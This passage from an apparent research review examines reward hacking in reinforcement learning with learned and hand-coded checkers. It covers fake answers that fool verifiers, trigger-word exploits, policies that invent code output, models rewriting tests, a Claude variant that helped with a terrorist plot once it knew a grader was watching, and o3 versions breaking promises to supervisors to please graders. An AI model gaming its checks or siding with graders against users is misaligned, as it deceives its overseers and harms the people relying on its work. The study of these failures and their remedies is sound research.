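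These exploits came from fitting errors. The researchers had trained the checker to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, but it accepted answers that GPT-4o rejected. The checker also failed on two other sets of problems. After training with the checker on one of these sets, which covered general science, the policy scored 35.9% on a separate science test. It had scored 36.4% before training, and training with the rule alone raised its score to 41.4%.

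In this experiment, the policy exploited some learned checkers but not others. With the general language model as the second stage, the policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rule alone, because it received credit for correct answers in unusual forms. The reward from xVerify, which is also a trained network, always stayed close to GPT-4o's marks.

xVerify is a discriminative checker, which means that it gives a verdict directly. The other two are generative, and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning gives an attacker something to steer. They tested the idea with 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and statements that the answer was correct. The generative checkers accepted many more of them than xVerify did.

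### Why DeepSeek chose rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already decided against learned rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules alone. One rule compared final answers with known ones or ran code against tests, and another checked the format. The company avoided neural reward models because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the whole process.

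In their published example of reward hacking, a helpfulness reward model's scores rose while the policy got worse at programming contests. This is not a direct comparison of learned and hand-coded checkers, because the reward model was never meant to measure programming, and the paper does not report a run in which a neural checker and a rule marked the same problems.

DeepSeek still used reward models to score general requests when training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. They kept the reward models because they could not write a dependable rule for tasks such as creative writing.

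A learned judge can produce a better policy than hand-written checks. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a computer through its screen, using two base models and three kinds of task. They rewarded the agents with either a benchmark's hand-written checks or one of three learned judges. Agents trained with the team's own judge, also called SeekJudge, completed an average of 29.8% of new tasks, compared with 26.5% for the hand-written checks and between 24% and 25% for the other two judges.

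The hand-written checks also measured the final success rates, which should have favoured the agents trained on those checks. Those agents did best on the training tasks but not on new ones. SeekJudge's advantage of 3.3 points is about 2.9 times its standard error, but it may come from a more informative reward rather than from fewer errors, because SeekJudge gives partial credit and scores individual steps.

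Hand-written checks can also misjudge whether an agent has completed its task. Wan and colleagues had people review 71 recordings on which the checks and another language model disagreed, and the reviewers sided with the language model more often.

### A hand-written rule that did worse than a language model

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating learned rewards as the main danger. The researchers built a task in which a program could calculate the true reward exactly, then trained the same policy against seven kinds of flawed checker.

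In the task, access rules allow or block an action by a software agent according to ten features, such as the tool it is trying to use and the role of the user. The policy, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can try them all and work out which features settled the decision.

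The true reward combines precision, the share of the named features that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation named:

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. One of the flawed checkers, the sufficiency proxy, asked only whether the named features were enough to fix the decision.

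Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that names only those three gets the maximum score on both the sufficiency proxy and the true reward. If it also names five irrelevant features, its proxy score stays at the maximum, because the eight features together still determine the decision. But its precision drops to 3/8, so its true reward falls to about 0.55. The policy learned to add irrelevant features in this way. In one run, the proxy reward was 0.940 at the end of training, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

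| Checker used in training | True reward at the end (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |
| Recall only, with no penalty for extra features | 0.692 |
| Stated decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random mistakes about which features the explanation named | 0.821 with 5% mistakes, 0.641 with 30% |
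| Similar features treated as one | 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs |
| Access rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |

The sufficiency proxy has no trained component and computes exactly what its designers specified, so the exploit came from a gap in the specification. The language model did no measurable harm, as the run that used it ended level with training on the exact reward, which averaged 0.871.

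This supports learned judges less than it appears to, because the language model only listed the features each explanation named, and the exact program did the rest. A judge that had to decide whether an explanation was good would have had many more chances to make an error. The judge was also used in only one run.

Arunkumar and colleagues looked for a property of the checkers that would explain the results. They measured each checker's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether it was optimistic, meaning that it scored explanations too high on average, or pessimistic. In their first set of runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training roughly followed

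loss = b × selection error × share of steps that taught the policy anything,

where b was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A step teaches nothing when every answer to a question gets the same reward. For example, with a selection error of 0.2 and useful rewards in 60% of steps, the predicted loss is about 0.22 for an optimistic checker but 0.09 for a pessimistic one. An optimistic checker can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit for good answers.

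When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second base model, the effects went in the same direction but were smaller. The sufficiency proxy did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The value of b for optimistic checkers fell to 0.565. All the trained models had around 4 billion parameters, and each run in the first set lasted only 150 steps. An attempt to train on real access rules taught the policy little because the task was too easy.

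### Which false positives a policy learns to exploit

A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The experiment with the trigger word "python", mentioned earlier, shows that it matters a lot which wrong answers the checker accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a correct rule-based checker and planted flaws in it, so they always knew the policy's true accuracy.

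Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums before training. Rewarding the word "python" cut its final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and rewarding "Certainly" cut it to 64.3%. When the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, accuracy still reached 82.2%.

A checker that randomly accepts half of wrong answers does little damage, because a right answer always earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0.5 on average, and the policy can make acceptance more likely only by being right. If the checker instead accepts every answer that contains "python", the policy can learn to include the word and earn 1 every time, whether or not the answer is right.

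The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned the kind of answer in which each word tends to appear, rather than just adding the word to its usual answers. With "Certainly", it wrote an ordinary worked solution, which was often right, while with "Python" it wrote code and then made up the output. For the sum above, it wrote a short program and reported −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

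Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question, and an answer's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose five of ten answers are right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The conditional advantage of a phrase is the average advantage, under the correct checker, of the answers that contain it. A phrase that appears in three right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, while a phrase that appears in one right answer and three wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −0.5.

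The other factor is how often the phrase appears before training. The researchers trained a separate model for each of about 60 short trigger phrases and gave full details for four of them. The last column below is the product of the two factors, scaled to 1,000 answers.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | Product per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
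| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | −17 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | −8 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | +11 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | +33 |

Gupta and Joshi write in their survey of verifier errors that the drop in accuracy follows the product of these two factors, but only one of the four results fits. The phrase "reason step by" has the most negative product, about −17 (128 answers × −0.13), and did by far the most damage, leaving a policy that repeated its instructions over and over. The phrase with a product of −8 did almost no harm, while both phrases with positive products did some.

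Egashira and colleagues describe two factors separately instead of multiplying them, which fits the four cases better. A phrase that usually accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear if it starts out rare, because genuine rewards for right answers make it rarer before false rewards can make it common. If it is common from the start, the false rewards can outweigh the genuine ones. A phrase that usually accompanies right answers spreads along with them. Once nearly every answer contains it, nearly every answer earns full reward, so the reward no longer drives the policy to improve.

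Some flaws never affected training because the policy could not produce the outputs that triggered them. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" on these problems, so it learned almost as if the checker were correct. Flaws that rewarded answers of a certain length were also hard to exploit, and in most cases the checker accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training.

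A checker with a lower error rate could even produce a less accurate policy. One flawed checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, and the policy's accuracy levelled off early. When the researchers changed the checker to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the policy ended up less accurate. The one-sided reward had apparently trained the policy to err in that direction.

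### Why reward can rise while accuracy falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of how such false positives spread. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is p, but the share of answers that are right is only p × (1 − q). They proved that reward rises while accuracy falls whenever

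p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p).

Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers (p = 0.6) and 20% of those are wrong (q = 0.2). Over a short period of training, p rises by 0.01 and q by 0.02. The extra acceptances add 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to accuracy, but the increase in the share of accepted answers that are wrong removes 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Accuracy therefore falls by about 0.004 although the reward has gone up.

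Two effects determine whether q grows. First, accepted wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so their influence grows as they become more common. Second, a change that makes right answers more likely than rejected ones can favour accepted wrong answers even more. This effect can also work in the other direction, and if it is strong enough, the share of wrong answers shrinks.

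Neither effect depends on whether the verifier is a program or a network. If a rule and a neural network accepted exactly the same answers, a policy that could not inspect either would learn the same thing from both. The theory covers only fixed verifiers that accept every right answer and give rewards of 0 or 1, not reward models that developers keep retraining.

Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record cannot show whether any accepted answers are wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors had earlier proved a similar result about corrupted rewards. Every experiment in this section therefore needed a second measure of success, such as GPT-4o's marks or an exact calculation.

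### Patterns across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and concluded that whether a policy can exploit a checker's errors matters more than how often the checker makes them. Policies often tolerated many random errors. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

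If the checker wrongly accepts a share f of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share g of right ones, and these errors are random, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

1 − f − g.

With 40% of rewards reversed, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, a difference of 0.2. Training still favours right answers, though more slowly. At 50% the difference is zero, so the policy can't learn from the rewards which answers are right. The difference doesn't fully predict whether training works, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

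Errors that a policy could exploit did much more damage. In one study, a language model judge accepted phrases that merely introduce an argument, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, training against a judge that answered only yes or no collapsed in five of ten runs on one set of mathematics problems, mostly because the policy learned to submit nothing.

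These two judges were learned, and the survey does find that generative judges more often accept wrong answers, while rules that compare answers mostly err by rejecting right ones. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

But Gupta and Joshi argue that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is learned. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. By contrast, the hand-coded rule that Helff and colleagues studied accepted lists of trains instead of a general pattern, and the editable tests in Countdown-Code let some models give themselves full marks. Gupta and Joshi conclude that replacing a rule with a judge makes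 training more dangerous only if the policy can trigger the judge's false positives.

The survey includes the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues, and takes its distinction between random and exploitable errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm the experiments above. Its evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most used mathematical tasks. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of results across studies, not their size.

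### Differences besides the checker

All the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had access to the right answer, whereas a typical reward model has to judge an open-ended response on its own. Comparing two answers is much easier than judging quality, so the success of xVerify may be weak evidence about reward models for helpfulness or writing style. The two-stage design also limited the comparison, because the language model could add false positives to those of the rule but could never remove any.

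Outside the laboratory, developers tend to use learned rewards where they can't write a good rule, as DeepSeek did for general requests. If policies exploit reward models more often in practice, part of the reason may be that these tasks are harder to judge by any method.

The strength of the policy also matters. The general language model that Huang and colleagues used as a second stage accepted 12.3% of the fake answers, but the policy did not exploit it in training. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaws. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave one of their models more preparation before reinforcement learning, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the sufficiency proxy rose from an insignificant 0.017 to 0.087. A rule that a 7-billion-parameter model does not exploit in training could therefore still fail with a much more capable one.

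Size is a less convincing explanation for the differences between checkers. The larger version of xVerify had twice as many parameters as the checker that the policy exploited, but a version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted only 0.1% of the fake answers, while a mathematics model with 72 billion accepted 12.0%. But Huang and colleagues tried only the larger version of xVerify in training, and it differed from the exploited checker in both training data and design, so they did not establish that giving a verdict without written reasoning made it robust.

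The measure of true reward can also be wrong. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 answers, but those were ordinary answers, not ones that a policy had learned to produce for a high score. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. If a policy learned to exploit an error that its checker shared with GPT-4o, both scores would rise and the training would look sound. Egashira and colleagues and Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with an exact solution, but this excluded the open-ended tasks for which developers most need learned rewards.

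## Can one mechanism explain both kinds of exploit?

Exploits of learned and hand-coded rewards could have a common explanation in what optimisation does to any imperfect score, in how the flaw got into the score, or in what the policy has learned about graders. An explanation can hold in one of these respects and fail in another, so each needs its own test.

### Optimising an imperfect score

Skalse and colleagues give the most general account. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, whether the functions were learned or hand-coded. Apart from trivial cases, this makes every proxy hackable unless it ranks all possible policies the same way the true reward does. The proof is short if a policy can choose randomly between two other policies at the start of a run, with any probabilities, and follow the chosen one throughout.

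Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and that neither gives every policy the same value. They then share a best policy and a worst one. A mixture can follow the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest, so any other policy must match some mixture on each reward. If a policy matched the 60% mixture on the proxy but the 40% mixture on the true reward, the 50% mixture would be worse than that policy on the proxy and better on the true reward, which would make the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

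Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies that choose afresh at every step, even when the comparison includes only nearly optimal ones. But for a finite list of policies, some proxy can differ from the true reward without ever reversing its ranking of two policies, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently.

The theorem applies equally to a reward model and a boat-race score. However, Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, such as one that solves climate change when the agent is being trained to wash dishes. Training is unlikely to find such policies.

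An explanation must also cover why training would reach the bad policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric one. Suppose a cleaning robot can divide nine hours between a kitchen and a bedroom. Its owner values each kitchen hour at 2 points and each bedroom hour at 1, but the proxy swaps these values. Training starts with an idle robot and changes its schedule in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which adds two bedroom hours for every kitchen hour.

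When the day is full, the robot spends 3 hours in the kitchen and 6 in the bedroom, which gives a proxy of 15 and an owner's value of 12. The owner gained while the robot had spare time, but now the proxy can rise only if bedroom hours replace kitchen hours. Training therefore ends with 9 bedroom hours, which raises the proxy to 18 and lowers the owner's value to 9.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the possible behaviours in any finite environment form a shape with flat sides, where each side is a limit like the one on the robot's hours. Training that takes the steepest path changes direction each time it meets a side, and after any of these changes it may start to lower the true reward. The risk is greater when the reward used in training differs more from the true reward.

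They tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. These experiments involved no learned reward model and no bugs, so the rise and fall seen in reward-model experiments can occur without a fitting error or an implementation fault. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism in optimisation itself. But results from random rewards are weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, and the geometry does not explain why the robot's proxy had the wrong values.

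A random proxy may also be one that no designer would choose. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

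In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journey times. The correlation fails when cars stop on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers rarely do. A reward model also fits the definition, because it should predict judgments of the starting policy's answers reasonably well. Laidlaw and colleagues examined four hand-coded proxies and one learned proxy. All five correlated with the true reward under the trusted policy, but optimising each one without restrictions produced a policy worse than the trusted one.

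On this account, designers trust a bad proxy because they check the score against behaviour they expect, and optimisation exposes the proxy by moving the policy away from that behaviour. But under the threshold, a language model that cheats on a tenth of its tasks would not count as reward hacking if it had improved enough on the rest to beat the trusted policy.

### Goodhart's law and compression

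*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. The table matches each way with an exploit of a learned evaluator and an exploit of a hand-coded one.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Learned evaluator | Hand-coded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | The best-scoring answer of many is overrated | A wrong program happens to pass a few tests |
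| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A reward model overrates padded answers | A braking simulator records an enormous force as zero |
| Causal | An action changes the measure without serving the goal | A claw blocks the camera that the raters rely on | A model rewrites its tests |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | A model writes praise of its own answer for a language model judge | A model reads the checker and submits an empty file |

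How to classify individual cases is debatable, but no variant is limited to one kind of evaluator. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of an extremal failure is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The gauge is not a learned model, and its error is more like the braking simulator's than like any error in a neural network.

Some of these variants explain more than others. The regressional variant is based on the same simple model that Gao and colleagues used, so it predicts how far high scores will overstate quality. The extremal variant gives developers a reason to look for trouble in unusual behaviour. Applied to CoastRunners, however, it only restates that the score stopped tracking the race once the boat reached the lagoon, and doesn't identify the cause, which was the missing reward for progress.

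Wang and colleagues propose a single cause in what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but an evaluator reduces them all to one score. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then receive the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. If the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, they may preserve the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

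The compression hypothesis fits the train puzzle well. The checker gave the same score to a general rule and a list of directions, and the list was easier to write. But in Wang and colleagues' notation, the true objective also reduces all those features to one number, so compression alone can't explain the exploit. The proxy must also give equal scores to answers that the true objective would separate, or rank them in a different order. Adding that condition comes close to restating the definition of a hackable reward.

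Some exploits also do not fit all three parts of the hypothesis. The CoastRunners scoring rule never adapted to the boat's behavior. An agent that overwrites its score would succeed even if the original score had captured everything its designers wanted.

### Where nothing was learned

The non-robust-features and superposition accounts of adversarial examples both concern what a network learns in training. The CoastRunners score, the faulty braking simulator and an editable test file have no learned features, so neither account can explain why they reward the wrong thing.

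The policy is usually a neural network, and its learned features may affect which exploits it finds, but the error that makes an exploit rewarding is still in the score or the environment. Some searches do not use a neural network even for the policy. For example, the evolutionary search that turned a circuit into a radio worked directly on the circuit's configuration.

Learned features could still explain many exploits of reward models, trained verifiers and learned simulators, but only those caused by fitting errors. If raters prefer flattery and a reward model accurately reproduces that preference, the cause is the raters' preference.

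Two other ideas about adversarial examples don't require learning. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. The same small change to every input would shift the total of a hand-written formula with 100,000 inputs and fixed weights as far as it shifts a trained model's. The other idea is that some errors are too rare for random testing to reveal, but a directed search finds them. This was true of the network that separated two nested spheres, and it could also be true of a bug that only an extreme aircraft landing triggers.

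Rare errors therefore link the two kinds of exploit, but only loosely, because this link doesn't explain why the errors exist. A network may misjudge an input because of the examples it was trained on, while a program may fail because its author reserved too little memory for a number. A theory that covers both has to leave out the features that made adversarial examples a problem particular to trained models.

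### Policies that learn about their graders

A common cause might instead lie in the policy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic evaluation or a monitor. A reward-seeking model could exploit a flawed test suite and a flawed reward model for the same reason.

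The habit is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a well-meaning model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

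They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

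A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over harmless matters such as the use of double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between other parties.

Learning to cheat on flawed tests also apparently made one model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat in this way, and its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

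The Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment at Anthropic. Researchers trained a version of Claude in the worst environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. It behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that did not involve hacking or grading. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do, such as helping with a terrorist plot.

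Why would training produce such a habit? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how a trait can spread although the reward never refers to it. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. When training only changes how likely each answer is, the equation reduces to

change in the trait's share = covariance of the trait and the growth factor,

where the growth factor is the number by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose half of a policy's answers have some trait. If training multiplies their probabilities by 1.1 and all the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait's share rises to 55%. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that correlated positively with quality spread, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread at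 all.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. One hypothesis about these pressures, from the forum post *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 1,000 training steps are divided equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 opportunities to earn reward, but with 100 environments it has only 10. A policy that works out what each grader rewards has 1,000 opportunities in both cases. In the post's toy model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even when it starts out very rare.

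This argument applies to any mix of programs and networks used as graders, which makes reward-seeking the best candidate for a shared cause in language models. The evidence is still indirect, because Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about what graders prefer and did not compare how often one model exploits flaws in learned and hand-coded graders. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* comes closer to a comparison. It uses four games whose loopholes include a proxy metric, reward tampering and self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes, but they could do so without a general concept of reward.

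Reward-seeking cannot explain the older cases either. The agent in CoastRunners could learn to circle without any notion of a grader, because circling had earned points. Højmark and colleagues likewise note that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. Even models that do pay attention to graders may have different motives for doing so. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and states that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

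The policy still matters, because models given the same opportunities to cheat do so at very different rates. The security startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. A model with a low rate might still be seeking reward, behaving honestly because it expects graders to reward honesty.

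### Do the same remedies work?

If exploits of learned and hand-coded rewards share a cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. The KL penalty described earlier, which developers mostly use with reward models, limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. Laidlaw and colleagues tested such limits on both kinds of reward.

They proved a guarantee that depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. Measure each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

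true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ).

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much more often the new policy does things that the trusted policy rarely does. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the trusted policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

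Suppose r is 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 must have a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If it moves further away, so that its proxy gain rises to 1.1 and χ² to 4, the lower bound falls to about −0.13, and a true gain is no longer guaranteed.

χ² reacts much more strongly than KL divergence when a rare action becomes common. In the earlier example of a worthless answer that became a thousand times more common, the KL divergence was only 0.006 nats, but χ² is about 1.

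What the limit compares also matters. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there, because small changes in actions can add up. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

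The table shows the median true reward in five tasks. Higher is better, and the traffic and blood sugar figures are in thousands.

| Task and type of proxy | Trusted policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, hand-coded | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic, hand-coded | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
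| Blood sugar, hand-coded | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering, hand-coded | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model answers, learned | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Every policy ended up worse than the trusted one without a limit and better than it with the χ² limit. The KL limit on actions helped with the learned reward but hardly at all with the epidemic or blood sugar tasks, probably because the tasks differ in length. A language model earns its reward for a single response, so its choices cannot build up over many steps as insulin doses do, and the two ways of comparing policies give the same result.

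The experiment is a limited test of a shared cause. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each limit using the true reward, which developers normally can't see. The "true" reward for language model answers was a larger reward model, which a policy could also hack given enough optimisation, so they left the last cell of the table empty. In the blood sugar task, they used patient health as the true reward and cost as the proxy, whereas Pan and colleagues had done the reverse. Strong optimisation of either measure harmed the other.

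A limit also can't make up for a goal that the proxy leaves out. In the traffic and blood sugar tasks, training with the χ² limit achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task, where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, it achieved only 11%.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach in the same five tasks. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy, and train for the best result under the worst of them. With rewards rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, this means maximising

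r × proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − (proxy reward)² ).

A lower r makes training more cautious. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy reward rises from about 0.5 at r = 0.9 to 3.2 at r = 0.3. For each task, the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.9 for blood sugar, 0.7 for the epidemic, 0.3 for traffic, and 0.4 for the tomato task and the language model. The amount of caution therefore did not consistently depend on whether the reward was learned.

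The policies Liu and colleagues trained did better in the worst case than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case result is partly expected, since Liu and colleagues trained specifically for the worst case. They also tested a remedy designed for learned rewards, which combines several reward models so that the policy has to satisfy more than one. It improved the language model's true reward only a little, and did worse than their own method in the worst case.

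Limiting how far a policy drifts from a trusted policy works for both kinds of reward, but this supports a shared mechanism only in optimisation. Stopping training very early would also prevent most exploits, whatever their source. A limit keeps the policy near behaviour for which the score is fairly reliable, but it doesn't fix the flaw. It also restricts good solutions that the trusted policy would rarely find.

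Other remedies remove the flaw itself, and these depend much more on its source.

| Remedy | Source of the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on found failures | Fitting error | The attack by Bukharin and colleagues stopped working after two rounds |
| Rewriting the rule | Specification gap | Renaming the trains almost closed a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 between the original and stricter tests |
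| Patching the code | Implementation fault | StarCraft units stopped escaping to the built-in player after a change at the boundary |
| Isolating the grader, with other restrictions | Tampering and other shortcuts | The average exploit rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |

These results come from different tasks, so their sizes aren't comparable, but we can still ask whether each remedy could work elsewhere. Retraining can't fix a scoring formula or a test file, because neither has learned parameters. Isolating the grader would not have stopped the boat from circling, because the boat never altered the scoring program.

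Hand-written code can also fix some flaws in trained networks, so the type of remedy does not always match the source of the flaw. A hand-written rule was enough to defeat the passing attack on KataGo because programmers could describe the error precisely. They could not describe the cyclic attack so simply.

Developers might not need to find each flaw if the remedy targets the policy. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a method from the startup Goodfire that uses probes, small models that detect particular concepts in a larger model's internal activity. In one test, models were given mathematical puzzles and access to an answer file they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to look almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to penalise this behaviour during training, and Booth reports that the method sharply reduces cheating.

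Early tests suggest the method can also make models less likely to tell users what they want to hear, and medical image classifiers less likely to rely on misleading clues. It therefore seems to help with exploits of an answer checker, habits that human approval encourages, and errors in networks trained without rewards. Developers still have to decide which concepts to penalise, and Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A policy might also learn to cheat in ways the probe does not detect, since the probe is itself a trained model.
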